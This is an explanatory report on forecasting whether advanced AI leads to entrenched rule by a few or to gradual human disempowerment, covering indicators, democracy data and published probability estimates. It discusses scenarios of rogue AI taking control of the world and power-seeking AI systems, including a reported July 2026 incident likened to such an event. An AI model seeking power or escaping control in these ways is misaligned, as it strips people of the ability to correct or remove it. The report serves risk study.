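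A world regime might reduce some of the dangers to itself. Jebari and Adler calculate that if the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse stayed at one in six per century, the total risk over 1,000 years would be 84 percent. At that rate, no government of people could have more than a 16 percent chance of lasting that long. But they expect a system of world governance to lower the risk considerably, mainly by preventing wars between great powers.

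Finally, forecasters don't know the rate, and averaging the possible rates understates a regime's chance of lasting. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to have an annual hazard rate of 2 percent or 0.07 percent. At the average rate of about 1 percent, it would have roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Its real chance is about 25 percent, nearly all of it from the case where the rate is 0.07 percent. Forecasters who think permanent rule is probably impossible should therefore still estimate the chance that they are wrong.

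### What an observer in 2100 could know

If a world government took power in 2060, a historian living under it in 2100 would know who ruled, and perhaps whether the government had survived a change of leader, a failed revolt or a serious hack.

An observer in 2100 could learn little about whether the government was permanent from its 40 years in power. A regime with a 0.07 percent chance of falling each year would have a 97 percent chance of lasting that long, and one with a 2 percent chance of falling each year would have a 45 percent chance. If she had initially thought there was a 10 percent probability that the regime was the more durable kind, she should now raise that to about 20 percent. She could hardly distinguish a regime likely to last 1,000 years from one likely to last a million, because both would almost certainly have survived to 2100.

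*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) examines the rule that things which have lasted longer tend to last longer in future. Ord shows that the rule can hold even if the thing never gets stronger, because each year of survival is evidence that its hazard rate was low all along. In one version, a regime that has lasted 40 years has an even chance of lasting another 40 and about a 4 percent chance of lasting another 1,000. This version requires that the hazard rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If hacks and other unforeseen failures keep the rate above some minimum, the effect eventually fades.

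To learn more, the historian would have to examine how the government worked. If every soldier was a machine, its supervisors had passed decades of hostile tests and it had no rivals anywhere, she would have good reason to expect it to last far longer than past regimes. But the government would control most of that evidence, and it would want its subjects to think resistance was hopeless. Even its own engineers could only test for failures they had thought of. No number of years in power could prove that the government was permanent.

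## Indicators that would tell the paths apart

People living under a bad regime in 2100 may be unable to tell whether it is permanent, but people could look much earlier for signs of which path the world is taking. An indicator is something observable that is more likely on one path than on another. Many trends that people cite as warnings, such as weaker democracy or a smaller share of income for workers, are likely on several paths, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

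### What makes an indicator informative

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the world is heading for either rule by a few people or gradual disempowerment, and thinks the two equally likely. She then sees an indicator that had a 60 percent chance of appearing on the first path and a 20 percent chance on the second. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, which is 3. Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives 3 to 1, so she should put rule by a few at 75 percent.

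If she looks for the sign and does not find it, the probability of rule by a few drops to 33 percent. The sign had a 40 percent chance of being absent on the first path and an 80 percent chance on the second, so the likelihood ratio is one half.

A fall in labour's share of income would not help tell the paths apart, because AI that replaces workers would cause one on either path. If the fall has an 80 percent chance on both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who starts at 50 percent should stay there, however steep the fall.

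The same fall could still help someone who thinks the world may be on neither path. Say she starts with 10 percent for each path and 80 percent for neither, and a fall has only a 40 percent chance if the world is on neither. Seeing the fall then raises her probability for each path to about 17 percent. She has learned that some kind of trouble is more likely, but not which kind.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two organisations rate the same governments and rely on much the same news, two bad ratings are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

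All these probabilities are invented. Nobody can estimate the real ones from past cases, because no country has yet gone down either path with advanced AI. The arithmetic is mainly useful because it makes a forecaster consider how likely a sign would be if the theory she favours were wrong.

### How experts proposed and scored warning signs

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, systematically searches for the events before 2070 that would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It defines extinction as a population below 5,000, so its results bear only indirectly on futures in which humanity survives.

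The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom were worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would shift it a lot and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers that branches on whether each event happens and shows the new probability of extinction on each branch. The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, most with precise resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event has happened.

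Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the danger, then spent about a minute on each question. The most promising questions went into a longer survey, with about 20 minutes for each question. Eleven experts answered parts of that survey, so each question had only four to six expert answers.

The researchers scored questions by "value of information". A question scores well if the event has a real chance of happening and would greatly change the forecaster's mind. Scores are percentages of the highest possible value, which a question would reach if its answer settled whether extinction was coming.

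| Event | By | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy spending on AI, with alignment very difficult and too little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
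| No AGI that is aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Much less charitable giving, much more corruption, or a dramatic rise in autocracy | 2050 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Administrative disempowerment scored highest in both groups among the events that could happen by 2030. But most of the superforecasters' score came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent if it happened. That case accounted for half of the extinction risk this forecaster saw, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 110. The other seven superforecasters, on average, would hardly have changed their estimates.

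With so few forecasters, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold, and the group's average rose from roughly 0.25 percent to 0.94 percent.

Among questions about events that could happen by 2030, those drawn from expert interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Asking experts what would change their minds seems to work better than letting the public choose the topics.

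The indicator in the last row of the table is the one most closely related to totalitarianism, and both groups found it nearly useless for forecasting extinction. That makes sense, since autocracy can spread without killing everyone. The indicator would probably matter much more to a forecast of permanent dictatorship, but someone would have to repeat the study with that outcome to find out.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had to contain, arguably comes close to the power-seeking event in the table. In 2023, the superforecasters gave such an event a 38 percent chance by 2050, and the experts gave it 54 percent. If the attack counts, both groups should raise their estimates of the chance of extinction, though neither expected to raise them by a factor of more than about two and a half.

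### Administrative disempowerment before 2030

The expert who suggested this event imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life, for example by putting them on a blacklist, while the authorities failed to fix the problem. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* has the criteria in full. Any one of these is enough:

1. AI systems keep at least 1 percent of a country's people from much or all of their money for a year, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5 percent of GDP for that long.
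2. In a liberal democracy, AI systems stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.
3. AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3 percent of a country's residents for at least three months.
4. AI systems restrict access to the internet, or to parts of it that were legal, for more than 10 percent of the population for at least three months.
5. AI systems legally bar more than 5 percent of citizens from some kinds of housing or work, or from some areas, for at least a year.

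Most of these thresholds are high. The US No Fly List had 81,000 people in 2016, and a travel ban would have to cover more than a hundred times that many Americans to meet the third criterion. A government could meet the fourth more easily, by using AI to block one popular social network for a few months.

The probability on Manifold, a prediction market, was 34 percent, but this reflects little more than the opinions of the few people who had traded. The experts' average was 37 percent and the superforecasters' was 16 percent.

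A second market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, gave extinction by 2100 a 34 percent chance if administrative disempowerment happens and 8 percent if it does not. Together, the two markets imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, slightly higher than the ratio implied by the experts' average answers.

Both ratios compare extinction with survival. The ratio for telling rule by a few from gradual disempowerment is probably close to 1. A president using AI to strike opposition voters off the register would meet the criteria, and so would a bank's fraud software freezing a million accounts for reasons nobody could explain. Observers would learn more by asking who ordered the restriction and whether the people affected could get it lifted. The expert's original idea included a failed response, but the published criteria leave that out.

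An alarming event can also prompt a response that changes the path, which makes the event harder to interpret as an indicator. On the EA Forum, a reader asked why experts thought such a warning would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that very few experts had answered, and that people might not react strongly to this kind of harm. In a related study with many of the same experts, participants expected the risk to fall if AI systems killed many people or did great damage, because society would respond.

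### Latest values

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, and the American nonprofit Freedom House publish the two best-known sets of democracy scores. V-Dem's latest figures are in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Freedom House's scores are in *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Popular Information, 2026) quotes the official US statistics on labour's share of income.

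| Indicator | Path favoured | Latest value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem scores | Rule by a few, if they fall | 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, 18 more democratic | They rest heavily on expert judgement |
| Freedom House scores | Rule by a few, if they fall | 54 countries lost freedom in 2025, 35 gained | Overlap with V-Dem |
| Human share of police and military work | Rule by a few, if it falls | No established series | Headcounts do not show who does the work |
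| State revenue from labour | Either, if it falls | Over 80% of US federal revenue in 2025 came from individual income and payroll taxes | Income tax also covers investment income |
| Labour's share of income | Either, if it falls | 52.8% in US business, second quarter of 2026 | It was falling long before current AI |
| Concentration of computing power | Rule by a few, if it rises | No settled figure | Owners keep details secret |
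| Gap between internal and public models | Rule by a few, if it widens | No settled figure | Companies choose what to disclose |
| Lag of open-weight models | Rule by a few, if it lengthens | No settled figure | The answer depends on the test |
| Decisions delegated to AI | Gradual disempowerment, if they increase | Severe deference on moral or personal matters in under 1 in 1,000 conversations with Claude, December 2025 | Covers private users, not institutions |
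| Reversal of delegation | Neither, if it stays common | A few well-known cases, no established count | Those systems were easy to replace |

### Democracy scores

V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions, such as how freely journalists can work. By its count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 percent in 2005 to 74 percent in 2025. Freedom House found a similar change. The share of people living in countries it rates "Free" fell from 46 percent two decades ago to 21 percent now.

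India explains much of both changes. It has about 18 percent of the world's people, V-Dem now counts it as an autocracy, and Freedom House moved it from "Free" to "Partly Free" in 2021. Without India, each change would be only about a quarter as large. Population weighting also affects V-Dem's average democracy score, which is back at its 1978 level when countries are weighted by population but only at its 1995 level when they are weighted equally.

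V-Dem also recalculates its whole series every year. The Carnegie Endowment's figure for 2024 put the average person's level of democracy back at that of 1985, while the new edition puts it at that of 1978. The difference between the two mixes real decline with changes in the method. Comparing years within a single edition avoids this problem.

A more serious dispute is whether the decline is real. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, used measures that require less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that expert raters may have become more pessimistic, but cannot rule out that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways that only experts notice. Defenders of expert ratings reply that seemingly objective measures also involve hidden judgements, and that tests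 have not found such pessimism among raters.

Even if the decline is real, it is a long way from totalitarianism. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem founder Staffan Lindberg thinks the present wave is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent and consolidated.

Democracies have also proved fairly durable. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next two decades, a loss of about 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, around 40 percent of free countries would lose that status at some point before 2100, even if AI changed nothing. Forecasters should therefore expect a lot of bad news about democracy on every path and react only if the decline is much faster than this.

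Falling freedom scores are evidence for rule by a few over gradual disempowerment, because people could lose influence gradually while elections carried on as before. The scores of the countries that lead in AI are better evidence than the world averages. Guinea-Bissau had the largest fall of any country in Freedom House's latest ratings, but that hardly affects who will control advanced AI. China scored 9 out of 100, and the United States fell 3 points to 81, its lowest score since Freedom House began publishing the scale in 2002.

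Nord and colleagues are more alarmed about the United States. They no longer classify it as a liberal democracy, and they find that Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. They rate elections as stable so far. One would expect this combination early on if an elected leader were entrenching himself, but also if a president took as much power as he could and then lost the next election. The ratio for the two cases may therefore not be far above 1 until that election happens.

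### Labour's share of income and state revenue

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines labour's share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. According to Popular Information, it fell from 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers businesses outside farming and leaves out the government, so it is not a share of GDP, though journalists often call it one.

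This complicates the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) that labour's share of US GDP has been almost unchanged for over a century. Part of the difference comes from how labour's share is measured, but a fall of 11 percentage points in 26 years is hard to call stable.

It is still weak evidence about AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other things. The share had already fallen to 55.3 percent by early 2025 (Scheid, 2026), so most of the drop came before AI could have replaced many workers. Scheid thinks AI accounts for part of the recent rise in productivity. Output per hour rose 2.9 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), while the Bureau reports that hourly pay, after inflation, was practically flat over the year to the second quarter.

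The latest quarters may mark a faster decline, but small changes in this series are unreliable. The Bureau first estimated the share for early 2026 at 54.1 percent, then lowered it to 53.7 percent. Fortune (2026) had reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, a drop of less than one percentage point.

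A forecaster could learn more from who receives the income that workers lose than from how much they lose, because the same loss is consistent with either path. Rule by a few becomes more likely if most of the income goes to a few founders and officials, while gradual disempowerment becomes more likely if it goes to millions of shareholders in companies run by AI systems.

The share of state revenue that comes from labour measures more directly whether a government needs its people. But it could fall for a good reason, if voters who feared losing their influence taxed AI companies heavily and cut taxes on wages. The share would also fall if workers had lost their jobs, so one would have to know whether voters could still change the tax.

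### Control of weapons and computing power

The human share of police and military work should be one of the best indicators of rule by a few, since people who enforce a ruler's orders can refuse. Many countries publish police and military headcounts, but these don't measure how much of the work people do. An army could keep all 100,000 of its soldiers while machines did nearly all of the fighting. In China, police departments that bought more AI kept hiring, so their headcounts would have looked normal.

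A better measure would be the smallest number of people who would have to cooperate to clear a large protest from the capital. If that number fell from 5,000 to 50, a ruler would have much less to fear from refusal. A likelihood ratio of 3 or more seems reasonable for such a fall, particularly if one office controlled all the machines.

Outsiders would find this hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Two police robots could be physically identical even if only one would refuse an illegal order.

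The next three rows of the table concern how far a few people are ahead of everyone else in AI. A company whose best internal model was two months ahead of its public one could not hide much. If the gap were two years, and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were even further behind, the company's leaders could have abilities that no court, rival or journalist understood.

Months are a poor measure of these gaps when the pace of progress changes, because an advantage could grow while the lag in months stays constant. If progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, as METR concluded, a three-month lag now represents as much progress as a six-month lag used to.

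A wide gap also has innocent explanations. A company might hold back a model because it could help people make weapons, and governments might restrict open-weight models for the same reason. The gap is more suspicious if nobody outside the company can examine the model. METR's access to Anthropic is mildly reassuring on this point, despite the redactions.

Concentrated computing power makes rule by a few more likely. Spreading it widely would reduce that risk but make gradual disempowerment more likely, because competition among many companies is part of what drives gradual disempowerment. Low concentration would therefore not show that people were safe. Ownership figures can also mislead, because a government could take control of data centres that belong to ten different firms.

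### Delegation and its reversal

The best data on delegation to AI come from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, and concern people asking about their partners and moral dilemmas. Gradual disempowerment depends more on ministries, courts and companies, but no established data series tracks how many of their decisions AI makes.

One possible indicator is how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations. If that rate fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent over five years, the system might have improved, or the officials might have stopped checking. An auditor could find out by secretly inserting wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch. If they used to catch 80 percent and now catch 5 percent, they have kept their formal authority but no longer exercise it.

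Governments have sometimes taken decisions back from automated systems. In August 2020, the British government abandoned an algorithm for school-leaving grades in England four days after students received their results. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automatically calculated welfare recipients' supposed debts, ran for about four years before the government dropped it and agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars.

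These cases show that courts and angry citizens can reverse delegation, but neither system was AI in the modern sense and both were easy to replace. Teachers in England had already predicted their students' grades, so the government used those. If a government switched off a system after the people who used to do the work had left, that would be much stronger evidence against gradual disempowerment. Failed attempts by several governments to do so would be among the clearest evidence for it.

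### Signs of neither path

Voters still remove leaders who weaken democracy. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that rates 137 developing and transforming countries, cites Brazil and Poland as examples. Nord and colleagues count 18 countries that are becoming more democratic, 10 of which are reversing an earlier decline. They also find that when autocracies begin to democratize, 70 percent succeed.

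When people remove a bad government in 2026, it is good news but barely changes the odds. Rulers still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so people could do this whether or not the world was on a dangerous path. If a president lost an election in a country where machines already did most of the policing, and the machines obeyed the winner, rule by a few would look much less likely.

Gradual disempowerment would look less likely if citizens of a largely automated country voted to close a profitable AI-run industry and it then closed. A long halt in AI progress would make both paths less likely, but only while it lasted.

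### Signs that would come too late

Some signs would be almost conclusive but would appear too late to be of much practical use. If a government cancelled elections and robots cleared the streets, the country's path would already be obvious. The superforecasters' highest-scoring event has the same defect, because it would count as a warning only after a million people had died. Wages may also be a late indicator of lost influence, since they could rise until shortly before they collapsed.

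Earlier signs are weaker evidence, but several together can be as strong as one strong sign. A forecaster who gives rule by a few a 10 percent chance, and then sees five independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, should raise it to about 46 percent. But signs such as weaker legislatures, censored media and a loyal police force often have a single cause, and in that case five signs may provide no more evidence than two independent ones.

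The data might also get worse as the danger grew. V-Dem depends on experts who can judge a government honestly, and labour statistics depend on an office that can publish bad news. A ruler trying to escape all checks would have good reason to interfere with both. If a leading AI country stopped publishing figures it had released for decades, or barred outside testers from its best models, that would itself be evidence of a move towards rule by a few, and it would come early enough for people to react.

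## What published forecasts say and what they ask

A forecaster who watches for warning signs needs a starting probability. Published forecasts range from about 0.1 percent to 40 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in the questions, few of which are solely about rule by a small group or human disempowerment.

### Five AI worlds

The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak published *Five Worlds of AI* in April 2023 to make people's assumptions explicit. It describes five extreme ways the future could go.

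- In AI-Fizzle, progress soon runs out of steam, perhaps because better systems cost too much to run. AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did.
- In Futurama, AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People still use it as a tool, and on the whole it does a lot of good, for example by reducing poverty.
- In AI-Dystopia, the technology is much the same but the results are bad. Governments and companies watch people far more closely, many workers lose their jobs while a tiny elite gets rich, and people can no longer resist oppression by refusing orders.
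- In Singularia, AI improves itself until it resembles an alien civilization, and it looks after people like a benevolent god.
- In Paperclipalypse, AI is just as powerful but hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out.

Aaronson and Barak give no probabilities for their five scenarios. They say that the world could end up as a mixture of them or move from one to another, and that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it could belong to three of the five, depending on whether one sees life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

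Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have nevertheless assigned probabilities to the worlds on the list, in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). The probability of AI-Dystopia was 22.9 percent in February 2025 and 26.3 percent that August, by which time 245 people had made a forecast. Another reading with the same number of forecasters was 24.4 percent, so the rise may be mostly noise. The question closes at the end of 2049 and resolves on 1 January 2050.

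Manifold, where people bet with play money, has two markets on the same five worlds. The site's moderators are supposed to pick the winner of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* in 2150. The creator of *Which AI future will we get?* will pick the winner personally, using the market's probabilities as a guide, and calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

| World | Metaculus, for 2050 (July 2025) | Manifold, judged by moderators (December 2025) | Manifold, judged by its creator (May 2025) |
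|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

The two Manifold markets have the same options and the same date, yet the probability of extinction is about four times as high in one as in the other. Nobody who bets on either can expect to collect in 2150, so traders have little to gain, even in play money, by correcting a bad price. AI-Dystopia could have a lower probability on Manifold because the date is later. A world could be in AI-Dystopia in 2050 and leave it by 2150. The difference could also just be due to who took part.

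An AI-Dystopia need not be totalitarian. A country with mass unemployment, intrusive software and a few trillionaires could qualify as one even if its voters still changed the government every few years. If a third of AI-Dystopia futures involved rulers whom nobody could check, the 26.3 percent forecast would imply about a 9 percent chance of that outcome, but the one-third is invented, and no one has published a better figure.

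Some of the worst cases also fall outside AI-Dystopia. Aaronson and Barak assume AI in that world is no more powerful than in Futurama, so a dictator with superintelligence doesn't clearly belong anywhere on the list. Permanent human disempowerment is even harder to place. If AI systems ruled kindly and people could not remove them, the result would be Singularia, which Aaronson and Barak count as a good outcome. If AI systems took over and left people alive but poor, none of the five worlds would fit. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* similarly objects that the list groups futures by outcome and then represents each group by one typical example, chosen to be far from the others.

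### Surveys that join extinction with disempowerment

Newspapers most often quote figures from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The group asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

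This wording is unusual in covering permanent human disempowerment, but it does not separate it from extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 9 percent chance and disempowerment 1 percent would answer 10 percent, as would one who thinks the reverse. Respondents also had to decide what counted as "similarly" severe, and presumably only some would include a comfortable population with no say in anything. Journalists often left out the second half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines were about a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

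The question had no deadline. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that the answer was again 5 percent for another version limited to the next hundred years. Either the respondents thought nearly all the danger would come within a century, or they paid little attention to the date.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got a response rate of about 10 percent and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. On the same general question, the median had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only about two points, to 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question,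 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

The median can double this easily because many people answer in round numbers. If slightly fewer than half of a group say 10 percent or more and most of the rest say 5, the median is 5, but it can jump to 10 if a few people change their minds. Judging by the mean, opinion changed less than the doubling suggests. The answers are also nearly two years old, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

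The same survey shows how much wording can matter. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. The researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap between such similar questions. Replacing "extinction or disempowerment" with "disempowerment" might change the answer just as much.

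AI Impacts also asked researchers how concerned they were about particular scenarios over the next thirty years. Roughly 70 percent thought that authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers don't show how likely the researchers thought either scenario was, because a person can be extremely concerned about something that has only a 2 percent chance of happening.

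Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly adapted version of the 2023 question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the speakers began, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the AI researchers' mean. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper, gave the 2023 question word for word to 241 language models. Its result adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which includes earlier surveys.

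### Power concentration by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophic results from "power centralization" by 2030 at 18 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. They thought the chance would still be above 10 percent if governments and companies took practical precautions.

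The 18 percent chance of catastrophe within five years refers to a much milder outcome than the AI Impacts results do. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. If a few AI companies used their market power to overcharge customers by that much, it could count as a catastrophe under this definition, even if everyone kept the right to vote.

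The part about democracy is more relevant to forecasting rule by a few, but the 18 percent covers all three kinds of harm, and damage to democracy does not have to be permanent to count.

### Tournament forecasts of extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar summarizes their AI forecasts, which covered extinction, again meaning a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years.

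| AI-caused event by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts rated extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups apparently thought that most AI disasters that killed at least a tenth of humanity would leave many survivors. The forecasts do not cover who would be in charge of those survivors. A world in which AI systems ruled eight billion powerless people would not count as extinction or as a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity.

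Some arguments that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction don't apply to disempowerment. Several forecasters doubted that AI would kill everyone, since millions of people live in very remote places and hunting them down would take more effort than it was worth. That is a sensible reason to lower a forecast of extinction, but an AI that left remote villages alone because they were harmless could still control everything the villagers might want to change. Other arguments apply to both outcomes. For example, the forecasters disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems to AI because it was more efficient or refuse because it was too risky.

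After the tournament, the organizers asked what the chance of extinction would be if AGI existed by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. A large part of their optimism in 2022 therefore came from doubting that AGI would exist by 2070. The higher figures are more relevant for readers who now expect AGI in the 2030s and give these forecasts any weight.

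Metaculus asked a similar question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and got a similar result. In January 2025, the median of 44 forecasts was 1 percent and the mean was 19.1 percent, so a few forecasters must have thought extinction very likely.

### When sceptics and worriers nearly agree

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12 percent.

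But the two groups almost agreed on the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group said 40 percent and the sceptics said 30 percent.

These questions differ in both the period and the kind of harm, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed to the agreement. The period was certainly important, because the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. They mainly disagreed about how quickly disaster could follow.

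The wider definition comes closer to covering a bad future that people survive. A miserable police state would meet it if its subjects could answer honestly, but fear could make them claim to be happy. The society in *Brave New World* would not meet it, because its contented citizens would report that they were happy. Neither would a future in which people were well fed but had lost all influence over AI.

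The participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This may be the closest thing to a group forecast of human disempowerment. The concerned group evidently thought displacement before 2100 was much more likely than a catastrophe by then, so its members must have thought that many futures with displacement would not be catastrophic. But the question does not distinguish between futures where people permanently lose control and futures where they delegate most decisions but could take them back.

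### Ord's and Wildeford's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by about 2120, out of a one in six risk from all causes. He counts unrecoverable dystopias as well as extinction, so his figure covers permanent totalitarianism and, in most cases, permanent human disempowerment. But he gives only one combined number for these outcomes, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

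Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, separated the outcomes in a rough forecast he wrote in 2023. He was describing the state of the world at the end of 2100:

| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Wildeford's probability |
|---|---|
| Roughly as different from 2023 as 2023 was from 1946 | 73% |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
| The future is good for people, but society commits some other moral disaster, such as abusing digital minds | 6% |
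| AI is aligned and the future is very good | 5% |
| A dictatorship that someone set up with AI controls the world | 4% |
| Humanity is extinct for some other reason | 2% |
| A rogue AI has made humanity extinct | 1% |

His list is more useful here than most of the larger studies because someone living in 2100 could usually tell which entry had come true. He also considers survival under AI rule nine times as likely as extinction by rogue AI, while most surveys and tournaments focus on extinction. But the list is one person's guess, and he called it very tentative.

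The result depends heavily on the first line. Suppose a forecaster thinks Wildeford underestimated AI progress and lowers the 73 percent to 40 percent, but keeps the other lines in the same proportions to one another. The chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship rises from 4 percent to about 9 percent, and the chance of rule by a rogue AI from 9 percent to 20 percent.

### The forecasts side by side

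| Event | Horizon | Conditions | Forecasters | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Dystopia | 2050 | One of five worlds must win | 245 users of Metaculus, 2025 | 26.3% |
| AI-Dystopia | 2150 | One of five worlds must win | Users of Manifold, 2025 | 9% |
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| The same | None | None | AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% |
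| Catastrophic harm from power centralization | 2030 | None | 272 experts, 2025 | 18% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | None | 29 AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| The same | 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 23 experts; 78 superforecasters | 6%; 1% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | 11 concerned experts; 11 sceptics, 2023 | 20%; 0.12% |
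| Extinction, major population decline or very low well-being | 1,000 years | None | The same two groups | 40%; 30% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, including permanent dystopia | 2120 | None | Ord, 2020 | 10% |
| World dictatorship set up with AI | 2100 | None | Wildeford, 2023 | 4% |
| Rogue AI controls the world | 2100 | None | Wildeford, 2023 | 9% |
| Fewer than 25 people control the future | None | Superintelligence this century; alignment solved | nonplus, 2026 | 23% |
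| World totalitarian government that lasts 1,000 years | 1,000 years | None | Caplan, 2008 | 5% |
| Permanent totalitarianism | About a century | None | 80,000 Hours | 0.3% |

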